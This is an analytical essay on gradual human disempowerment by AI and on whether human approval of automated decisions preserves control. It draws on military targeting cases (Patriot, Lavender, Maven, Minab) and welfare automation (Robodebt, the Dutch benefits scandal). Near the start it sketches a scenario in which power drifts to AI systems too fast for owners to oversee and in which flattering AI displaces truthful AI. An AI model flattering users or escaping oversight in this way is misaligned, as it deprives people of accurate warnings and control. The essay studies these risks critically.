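The most damaging objection in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* is to the conclusion that humanity as a whole loses power. When wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. They can have AI systems invest for them, and governments can tax what the systems earn. The people who formally control the state should also keep control if the systems obey them. On this account, the process leads to a small, very powerful elite. The notes rate scenarios in which everybody loses power despite obedient AI as roughly a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what people want.

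Kulveit and colleagues discuss concentration of power but think power could also pass to the AI systems themselves, because the systems' work would be too fast, extensive and complicated for any owner to oversee. The critique includes an attempt to construct such a case, which turned out more convincing than expected. In this scenario, there are about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and customers who prefer flattering AI to truthful AI. Companies stop selling systems that give unwelcome warnings and eventually stop using them internally. The critique still describes the scenario as coherent but not very likely.

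This objection succeeds against the strongest version of the argument. But it is little reason for comfort about government, because if a few dozen people hold control, humans are still in control, yet the public can neither use that control nor resist it. Moon and Boudreaux describe an end state in which one small coalition decides everything, and a coalition of billionaires would fit that description as well as a coalition of machines.

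### Would loyal AI systems protect their users?

If everyone had a capable AI system working for them, people might keep their influence even after institutions stopped needing their labour. A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* compares such a system to prosthetic legs, which make a person more able, rather than a chair in which others carry them. The commenter disputes the premise that influence depends on being needed, and builds on the hope that citizens' AI agents could give people more say.

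Kulveit and colleagues accept part of this argument, since they propose AI delegates themselves, and Duvenaud calls loyal AI the biggest reason for hope. But he doubts that good advice would change people's incentives. Makers of clickbait already know what they are doing, and if each had a loyal AI, the market would still punish the one who switched to something more worthwhile. He also doubts that governments would allow loyal AI. Nobody wants AI that helps terrorists, but a government might also object to AI that could organise a really effective protest against it. Officials could end up with fully obedient systems while everybody else has restricted ones.

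An AI agent can tell a ministry what its user wants, but it can't by itself give the ministry a reason to comply. People without jobs couldn't threaten to strike, so they would have to rely on votes and courts. A loyal agent therefore helps most where votes and courts still have power over the government.

### Did earlier automation weaken democracy?

One argument against the premise that AI will end the state's dependence on people comes from nineteenth-century Britain. The country mechanised much of its textile industry and agriculture, yet Parliament extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. If machines made people politically dispensable, we would expect Parliament to have restricted the vote instead.

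Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complicated ones, which AI may also take over. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, likewise thinks AI could differ from earlier automation, because it automates cognitive work, spreads globally and matters to national security. The British example may support Kulveit and colleagues' theory. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* suggests that industry gave ordinary people unusual leverage by gathering workers in cities, where they could organise and strike, while states came to rely on mass taxation and on citizens' willingness to fight.

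That essay also acknowledges that historians have no single accepted theory of what caused democracy, so neither side can rely heavily on this history. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews the competing explanations and concludes that large-scale automation of labour and rising inequality threaten democracies most, with automated armies and cheaper repression adding to the danger. This conclusion is useful support for the view, but it depends on both disputed history and forecasts about technology.

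*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) challenges the same premise on different grounds, objecting that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. An interruption would give people more time, but it would defeat the argument only if progress never resumed or if people used the time to change the incentives.

### Does the argument prove too much?

Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a reply on an economics blog, asks, "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" It argues that an individual has almost no bargaining power against a society united against them, with or without AI, but that societies rarely unite in this way. The post expects that AI systems will rarely do so either. It predicts that those in China and America are unlikely to conspire with each other, that cheap copies will spread ownership widely, and that checks and balances will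 persist.

Kulveit and colleagues and Critch both describe institutions pushing people aside as they compete with one another. Neither account assumes that AI systems conspire, so the point about conspiracy does not apply to them. The question about control is harder to dismiss because it casts doubt on the premise that institutions were ever responsive to people. Duvenaud largely concedes it, saying that people already have weak control over states and have been protected by their usefulness instead.

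But usefulness to the state can't be all that protects people, because rich countries spend enormous sums on retired people, most of whom will never work or fight for the state again. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit claims only that usefulness explains most of civilisation's responsiveness to people, so votes, affection and habit could also play a part.

Kulveit could add that pensioners have allies among workers, who have parents, expect to grow old themselves, and would resent a government that broke its promise to pensioners. A state that needed hardly any workers would be free of that pressure too, and the retired would have to depend on their votes and whatever goodwill remained.

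## Does human approval hold up at speed in war?

In the invented region, the utilities dropped human approval because they lost good offers while waiting for it. Armed forces are under more pressure to hurry, since people can die when a decision is slow, but they have generally kept a person who approves each strike. Their record is some of the best evidence on whether approval still gives anyone control once machines determine how fast decisions must be made.

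*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why people may have little time to decide. Time is inherently scarce when events leave little of it, as when a missile is already in flight. The scarcity is induced when commanders press people to keep up with a machine even though events allow more time. An officer may have only one minute in either case, but if the scarcity is induced, her superiors could give her ten.

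The enemy's speed sometimes leaves commanders no choice but to decide quickly. But an officer checking whether a building is a barracks or a clinic can often take as long as she needs, because the building doesn't move.

Amoroso and colleagues argue that decision-support systems, where a person formally decides, need meaningful human control as much as autonomous weapons do. The person must be able to judge whether the system's reports are true, form a considered view of its recommendations, foresee the effects of following them, and reject them.

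### Nuclear warning

A nuclear missile typically takes less than 30 minutes to reach its target. In that time, officers have to detect the launch, judge whether the warning is real and brief a leader, who then decides how to respond. Advocates of AI in early warning hope that software will interpret sensor data faster and with fewer errors, leaving the leader more time.

Amoroso and colleagues think the hope that AI will give leaders more time is largely an illusion, because somebody has to check the software's answer. To use invented numbers, suppose analysts need six minutes to interpret the data and AI needs one. The leader gains five minutes if everyone trusts the AI. If officers spend four minutes checking its answer, the gain shrinks to one minute, and if they spend seven, the leader has two minutes less than without AI.

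Even if an AI system has done well in tests, officers still need to check its warning of a launch. Test results measure how often the system is right overall, so they can't show whether a particular warning is right, and a single false alarm could start a nuclear war. AI systems also make mistakes that people would easily avoid, as researchers have shown by designing inputs to fool them, so officers can't rely on their own sense of which cases are hard. Nobody may be able to explain quickly why the system reported a launch.

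No country has ever launched a nuclear missile at another, so every alarm of such an attack has been false. Developers therefore have no recordings of a real attack to test a warning system on, and they would have to estimate its detection rate from simulations.

One of those false alarms is also good evidence for keeping a person in the loop. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He reasoned partly that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. The system didn't supply that knowledge, and an officer who considered only what was on the screen might have passed the warning on. Still, one man's judgement is weak evidence of what others would do.

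Amoroso and colleagues see the major nuclear powers converging on the view that people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but the public pledges differ in scope. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision itself. Russia joined neither statement, and neither is legally binding.

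The word "informing" extends the 2022 pledge to the warning as well as the launch. A president who ordered retaliation after a false AI warning would comply with the 2024 statement. That president would be much like the human team in Critch's story, who start a war because they have false information.

None of this shows that AI would make nuclear warning worse. Amoroso and colleagues offer an argument without measurements, and an AI system might help officers dismiss a false alarm if they consulted it as one source among several. But a faster warning doesn't necessarily give the leader more time to think.

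### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Air defence crews often have even less time, and some of their mistakes have killed people on their own side. The American Patriot system fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and incoming missiles. Its software tracks and classifies objects, and its crew can let it fire automatically or make the decision themselves. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

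On 23 March a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, concluded that the software had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Tornado did not answer the electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft, probably because its equipment had failed. The Patriot crew, believing they were under attack, had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms, and they lacked communications equipment that would have given them a fuller picture of the airspace. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system might have classified the plane correctly.

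On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that officers responding to a false missile track ordered the battery to ready its launchers. They had not meant to order a shot, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. That would make sense under a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or over 4,500 friendly flights for every missile engaged. Crews therefore needed to be much more suspicious of alarms than their training had encouraged.

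The Tornado case complicates the idea that time is inherently scarce in war. The crew had only a minute if the object was a missile, but that deadline came from the software's classification. They could have discovered that they had more time only by questioning the classification. An official who receives an AI system's warning of an imminent blackout could face the same difficulty.

These shootings show that trained people who are free to refuse can still act on a machine's mistake, but not how often they do, because nobody investigates the cases where a crew rightly held fire. Waiting can also kill the crew if the missile is real, which is one reason Directive 3000.09 generally exempts supervised defences against sudden attacks from its senior reviews.

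### Gaza

Amoroso and colleagues' main example of induced scarcity is Israel's bombing of Gaza after the Hamas massacre of 7 October 2023. They rely on 2023 and 2024 investigations by the magazines +972 and Local Call. The magazines described three AI systems, Habsora ("the Gospel"), Lavender and Where's Daddy, which the Israeli military allegedly used to find targets. Staff in its targeting division then approved or rejected the systems' suggestions.

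The number of potential targets produced reportedly rose from 50 a year to 100 a day. An anonymous source compared the work to a factory, said there was "no time to delve deep into the target", and said superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. Another source called reviewers a "rubber stamp" and said they normally spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, just to make sure the target was male.

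A rough calculation suggests that this scarcity was induced. Checking 100 targets a day at 20 seconds each would take one person 33 minutes. At half an hour each, it would take 50 hours, or an eight-hour shift for six or seven officers. The calculation is only illustrative, because the figures for output and review time come from separate investigations and Lavender's lists may have been much longer. But an army that could act on 100 targets a day could presumably assign seven officers to check them.

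Officers would also have had an incentive not to refuse a target. If an officer wrongly overrides the system, her superiors may blame her personally, but if she accepts a bad recommendation, she can blame the system. Amoroso and colleagues add that the list shows the reviewer each suggested target, but she has to look for evidence against it herself. She is less likely to do so if her superiors reward high output.

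The investigations also reported that about 10 per cent of the systems' identifications were wrong, and that some of the people marked had only loose connections to armed groups, or none. The error rate is unverified. It comes from anonymous sources, outsiders can't check how the errors were counted, and the reports give no equivalent figure for analysts working without the software. Amoroso and colleagues conclude that Israel accepted that it was virtually certain to attack impermissible targets, and so broke the law of war, but their conclusion depends on the accuracy of these reports.

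The Israeli military disputes this account. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes the military's statement that such systems are "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process". Responding to the Lavender report in 2024, the military also denied using AI to identify terrorists and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

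Records of how long reviewers spent on each target, and how often they refused one, would help settle the dispute, but the military has not released them. If the sources are right, commanders made human approval almost worthless just by changing what they rewarded, even though reviewers kept their authority to approve targets.

### The American campaign in Iran

The United States has been more open about its targeting software. It attacked Iran alongside Israel on 28 February 2026 and used a decision-support platform called the Maven Smart System to help choose targets and weapons. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had used Maven's computer vision before. According to Airwars, a group that documents civilian deaths, the software helped identify targets for strikes on more than 85 sites in Iraq and Syria in February 2024.

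As CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains, the company Palantir integrates the platform, and the Joint Staff, regional commands, intelligence agencies and NATO allies use it. Central Command's version drew on 179 sources of data in 2024. The process runs roughly as follows:

- AI models search satellite and drone pictures and put a yellow box around possible targets.
- A user selects a target and sees which aircraft or other weapons could strike it, compared by time, distance and fuel.
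- The user orders the strike from the same screen and then watches its effects.

Officers previously needed eight or nine systems to do this. Language models let them query the data in ordinary English and look for patterns over time. Officers used Anthropic's Claude for this during the opening campaign, though The New York Times (2026) reported that it helps find points of interest and doesn't directly create targets.

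Maven resembles AI coordination across institutions because one agency's data can feed straight into another's decision. But people order the strikes, and the American users answer to one president, so Maven has no equivalent of AI agents bargaining for separate principals.

The platform helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) reports that the rate had settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives the White House's total of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when.

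It is unclear how long those humans had. A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many people worked at once, and planners had been developing Iranian targets for years. They had also reportedly added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing The Washington Post, describes this as a vast expansion of the database that staff had to review.

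CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting without making analysis less rigorous, but its evidence is mostly about speed and staffing. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American corps's targeting cell of about 20 people performed as well as one of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If both cells handled the same number of targets, each person in the smaller one was responsible for about 100 times as many. Decisions needn't be worse as a result, because the software does much of the collecting and sorting of data, but far fewer people are in a position to notice a mistake.

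### The school at Minab

One of the first day's strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* reports that the group has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children. Iranian state media have given higher totals. In September, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the building was the intended point of impact and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings.

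If the mission is right about the point of impact, the weapons went where people sent them, and the problem was what those people believed about the building.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside its perimeter. According to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times, a wall went up between them sometime between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website, but American military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. According to Just Security, the preliminary inquiry's core finding was that the Defense Intelligence Agency's outdated coding caused a targeting error.

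An analyst had apparently noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the analyst's note because their systems did not share information, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* attributes a different account to CNN's sources, who said that the target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence and that staff ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true. An official cited by Egypt Independent said that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

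Accounts of AI's part in the Minab school strike have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported much the same from its own sources. In October, people involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had included the site among its recommended targets, and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's report and adds that Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. It also says that specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, and that Bloomberg linked the lack of an assessment partly to staff cuts.

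David Petraeus, a retired general, said on 23 October that he believed a person made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its findings by then, and AI's role was officially unresolved. Most of what is known about the internal review comes from anonymous officials, often through a second news outlet.

Still, these accounts conflict less than they seem to. An agency kept an inaccurate record, Maven reportedly turned it into a recommendation, and people approved it. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* calls this a human error because people failed to check the intelligence, but it also says AI tools almost certainly helped track the target, model the strike or choose the weapon.

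Armed forces made similar mistakes before they had such software. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners misidentified the building, and military databases still listed the embassy at its old address. Lawfare argues that AI makes such errors more dangerous by spreading the effects of bad data faster and more widely. This is plausible, but one strike can't establish it. Testing this claim would require the error rate across all 13,000 targets and a comparable rate from an earlier war, and the Pentagon has published neither.

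Minab is more informative about what approval can achieve. As Semafor points out, reviewers who had only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. They could have studied it for 20 minutes instead of 20 seconds and still approved it. More time would have helped only if they had used it to check another source, such as a recent satellite photograph or the school's website. Petrov could dismiss his false alarm because he had other grounds for doubting it.

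There was probably time to check the target at Minab. The school had been separate from the base for about a decade, and spending an hour on each of the first day's 1,000 targets would have taken 25 analysts a 40-hour week. A review that long is feasible for fixed buildings, though not for mobile missile launchers. The United States chose when to attack, so if haste prevented a proper check, the shortage of time was self-imposed.

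It is also hard to see who could satisfy the tracing condition. The commander who approved the strike may have accepted responsibility without knowing how old the record was, and the people who kept the record did not choose the target. Responsibility was divided in the same way when a lender refused the woman because of her SCHUFA score, but the consequences were far milder. Civil agencies constantly use one another's records, so this part of the military evidence applies to them fairly directly, though their decisions are usually easier to reverse.

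Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the Maven software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. That could give the people approving strikes the independent information they lacked at Minab. But if CNN's sources are right, staff already had warnings and ignored them. Maven also can't correct the military's authoritative databases, so when an analyst finds a wrong entry, somebody still has to get the responsible agency to change it.

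## Do human reviewers correct automated decisions in public administration?

If human review works anywhere, it should work for benefit decisions, because the officials who review them usually have advantages that the people who approved the Minab strike lacked. They can phone the claimant, ask for another document or wait until the next day to decide, and a tribunal may later reverse their mistakes.

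Whether human review helps depends on how often reviewers catch the system's errors and how often they overturn correct decisions. Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer corrects 40 of those and wrongly changes 2 per cent of the 900 correct ones, which is 18, so the office ends up with 78 wrong decisions instead of 100. Now suppose the supplier improves the software so that it gets only 20 decisions wrong. At the same rates, the reviewer corrects 8 and wrongly changes about 20, leaving the office with about 32 wrong decisions instead of 20.

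This invented example counts every error equally, but a reviewer who gets 20 minor calculations wrong and prevents 8 evictions may well be worth having. The example still shows how a useful reviewer can become harmful when the software improves.

### Experiments up to 2023

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing what the AI suggested. People with AI did better than people alone, by a Hedges' g of 0.64 (roughly the difference in standard deviations). But they did worse than whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23).

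The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together did better than either alone (0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (−0.54). One team ran the same experiment on different tasks. In identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55, 73 and 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

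Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference on average, which is a reason to doubt that better interfaces will fix human review. The AI systems in these experiments are now old, and software has since improved at many tasks. More of those tasks probably now resemble detecting fake hotel reviews, where AI alone was more accurate than people working with it, than identifying birds, where the combination was more accurate.

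### Wrong advice

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the rules for American food benefits. These rules make a good test because they are complicated, but experts can usually agree on the right answer. The caseworkers help people apply for benefits and don't decide claims. The 31 who answered without help got 49 per cent right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers controlled how many of the suggestions were wrong.

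Without suggestions, caseworkers correctly answered 38 per cent of the 35 questions used to compare right and wrong suggestions. Compared with that score, right suggestions raised accuracy to 73 per cent and wrong ones lowered it by 18 percentage points. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy most on easy questions, from 75 per cent to about 30. Many caseworkers must have abandoned an answer they would have reached alone. The size of that fall is uncertain, though, because only four of the questions were easy.

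The caseworkers also rejected a lot of good advice. When at least 96 per cent of the suggestions were right, they scored only about 76 per cent. Their opinion of the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its real accuracy (0.04), and they followed a good chatbot about as readily as a bad one. They took a median of 37 seconds a question with suggestions and 38 without. The researchers asked them not to look up the rules, which they could have done in an office, but a reviewer can only look up a rule if something makes her doubt the answer.

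Experts who had already formed a view were harder to mislead. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI system's advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent, wrong advice led them to abandon a judgement that had been on the correct side of a 25 per cent threshold. In another 29, correct advice led them to fix a wrong judgement. The 560 include cases where the advice was right, so the share of wrong advice that misled experts must be higher than 7 per cent. Time pressure didn't make experts abandon correct judgements more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

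The effort a correction takes also affects whether people make it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help and corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. An office creates the same condition if staff must write a justification to override a decision but not to approve one.

Some of this research probably exaggerates the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who had no stake in the answers and earned more by finishing quickly. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks like those in their own jobs. A conscientious specialist may therefore do much better than the average participant. But officials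 with heavy caseloads and tight deadlines also have an incentive to work quickly.

### Reviewers with preferences of their own

Reviewers who don't defer to a system may still use it badly. In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock system for predicting crime. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their intuition, and explanations did not affect their trust. Officers like these can catch an error that conflicts with their experience but are unlikely to catch one that matches their intuition.

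Another series of Dutch experiments asked people to judge teachers using predictions that conflicted with other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than one from a human expert. But in one experiment, they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Civil servants tested shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal did not show this pattern. The researchers suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

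The European Commission's Joint Research Centre directly tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The study recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each was shown 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done arithmetic or played a trust game, and the professionals' pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed.

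One group of professionals worked without AI, a second used a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third used a "generic" system that considered both, strongly favouring men and slightly favouring Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of system they had and warned those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants followed the two systems equally often. Professionals without AI favoured women, those with the fair system showed no gender preference, and those with the generic system discriminated against women.

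The overseers failed to stop the biased system, even after a warning. They also overrode the fair one, partly to suit their own preferences, and most would have earned more by following either system throughout. Gaudeul and colleagues later interviewed 13 participants and found that they put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness. They also wanted to know when to override a recommendation and whether their past decisions had turned out well. EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The participants were private-sector employees doing an artificial task, so this is only indirect evidence about officials, but many officials don't find out how their decisions turned out either.

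### A trial in child protection

People did considerably better in a real public agency in Colorado. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial there covering 4,681 children reported as possible victims of abuse or neglect. Each weekday, teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. For a random set of families, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years. Using the score was optional, but the teams recorded it in at least 73 per cent of the cases where it was available.

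Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 per cent lower among children whose teams could see the score. A broader index of harm, built from six kinds of hospital visit, fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). The teams investigated about the same share of families as before, so the benefit seems to have come from better choices about which families to investigate.

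The score summarised a family's history with the agency but took no account of the new allegation, which the workers had just heard. When workers could see the score, they talked more about who had custody and what had recently changed. Almost all the gains came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty, and they did not result from investigating high-scoring children more often.

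This fits the meta-analysis, because the workers had important information that the software lacked. Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers with the score did better than the score would have done alone, but the law prevented them from testing this directly. The workers in the trial made the decisions themselves, using the score as an aid. An official who receives a finished decision to approve has less reason to gather the information that made these teams useful.

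### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme instead took most of the checking away from officials. The welfare agency had long compared the income that claimants reported with their tax records. If the figures differed, an official investigated and could ask the employer for payslips. In 2016, after a pilot in 2015, the government automated most of this work. The agency now wrote to claimants asking them to explain the difference themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier. If a claimant didn't reply or couldn't find her payslips, the system often spread her income evenly over the period her employer had reported to the tax office, which could be the whole year.

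This is wrong for anyone whose earnings vary, because Australian benefits depend on income in each fortnight. A simplified benefit might pay A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar the claimant earns above A$100 in that fortnight. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the other 13 and correctly receives A$6,500 in benefits.

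| | Her real earnings in each fortnight on benefits | Her earnings after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$650 |
| "Debt" | A$0 | A$5,850 |

She has reported everything truthfully and owes nothing, but the calculation produces a debt equal to nine-tenths of her benefits. Averaging would have given the right answer if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year. It works for people with steady wages, but they are the least likely to need unemployment benefits for part of a year.

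At the height of Robodebt, the agency pursued about 20,000 discrepancies a week, roughly as many as it had previously pursued in a year. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

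### Why nobody stopped it

Many people noticed the problem. In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the social services department advised that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the law. The 2015 proposal to ministers left this advice out. Front-line staff complained to their managers. From March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. Other claimants couldn't rely on the rulings because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level. In 2018 a law firm sent the social services department draft advice that averaging was unlawful, and the department never asked for a final version.

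The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017, but the departments misled the office about the legal advice, according to a later royal commission. The government did not stop raising debts from averages alone until November 2019, after advice from its Solicitor-General and with a test case in the Federal Court. The royal commission's 2023 report called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

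An official with the woman's payslips would have found the mistake in minutes, so removing the checks did a great deal of harm. But reviewing individual cases could fix only individual debts. Carney and the front-line staff could see that the rule itself was wrong, but they had no power to change it. The people who did had reasons to leave it alone, since the expected savings were already in the budget.

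Under Robodebt, claimants who never replied often had no human review. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on testing AI for public services, makes the more general point that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach a reviewer, though its experiment did not observe reviewers.

Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not AI. Any official could check its rule on paper, but the rule still lasted more than three years. In a complicated model, the error might have stayed hidden for longer.

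### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to score applications for childcare benefits by their risk of error or fraud, and having a nationality other than Dutch could raise the score. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials received no explanation of why the model had given an application a high score.

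An official in that position starts with a suspicion she can't test, and a missing signature may then seem to confirm it. The authority interpreted the law to mean that a small fault could cost a family its whole benefit for the year, and the highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until 2019. The authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

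The model was only one cause. Officials also targeted groups of parents without using it, and the harsh rule would have ruined families however the authority selected them. Adding a reviewer who had to apply the same rule would have done little for those families.

### Green's case for institutional oversight

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. Some restricted decisions made solely by machine, some required officials to keep discretion, and some required human involvement to be meaningful. Green argued that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which the evidence doesn't support. People struggle to judge the quality of an algorithm's advice, and they often make the decision worse when they override it.

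Green also objects that these policies legitimise bad systems. An agency that wants to use a questionable algorithm can promise that an official will check the results. The promise reassures legislators and courts, so they don't ask whether the agency should use the algorithm at all. On this argument, an ineffective reviewer is worse than none, because a system without a reviewer would get more scrutiny.

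Green proposes "institutional oversight". Before using an algorithm in a decision, an agency would have to justify doing so and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public, or bodies accountable to the public, would then review the justification and could refuse permission.

Robodebt supports the proposal. The agency already had files from years when officials had collected payslips. If it had tested income averaging on 1,000 of them, it would have found many false debts, and a duty to publish its legal justification would have made the 2014 advice public. The Colorado trial shows that a public agency can test how its staff use a tool, although it took 17 months.

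The proposal favors existing human processes, because agencies would have to justify a new algorithm with evidence, while the current process, however slow or prejudiced, could continue untested. Agencies might also learn to write the required justification as mechanically as reviewers now click "approve". Green's requirement of evidence helps, but someone outside the agency has to be able to judge that evidence.

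### The case for fewer human overrides

Other scholars start from the flaws in human decisions. Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai argue in *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022) that critics compare algorithms with an ideal official when they should compare them with real ones, who get tired, forget things and treat similar cases differently. Cass Sunstein argues in *Algorithms, Correcting Biases* (2019) that a well-designed algorithm can avoid such errors, and that designers can also prevent it from discriminating. For example, one can check for racial bias by running an algorithm again with only the applicant's race changed, which nobody can do with an official.

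Sunstein relied on a study of bail in New York City by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), who trained an algorithm to predict which defendants would fail to return to court. In their simulation, the algorithm could have cut such failures by up to 24.7 per cent while detaining as many people as the judges did, or detained up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without increasing failures. The judges had released many of the riskiest defendants, partly because they gave too much weight to the current charge.

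If an algorithm is that much better, an official who overrides it will usually make the decision worse. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) found that 90 per cent of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On this view, an agency should test its algorithm thoroughly, correct it for everyone when it goes wrong, and let officials depart from it only rarely. Claimants would then be treated more consistently, whichever official handled their file.

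The other 10 per cent of judges were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of information that it lacked. The Colorado teams did the same. A general ban on overrides would lose this benefit. It would be better to record every override, check how it turned out, and give more discretion to the people, and in the kinds of case, where overrides help. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, also reports evidence that defendants' race influenced judges' departures from algorithmic advice in sentencing, which is another reason to keep such records.

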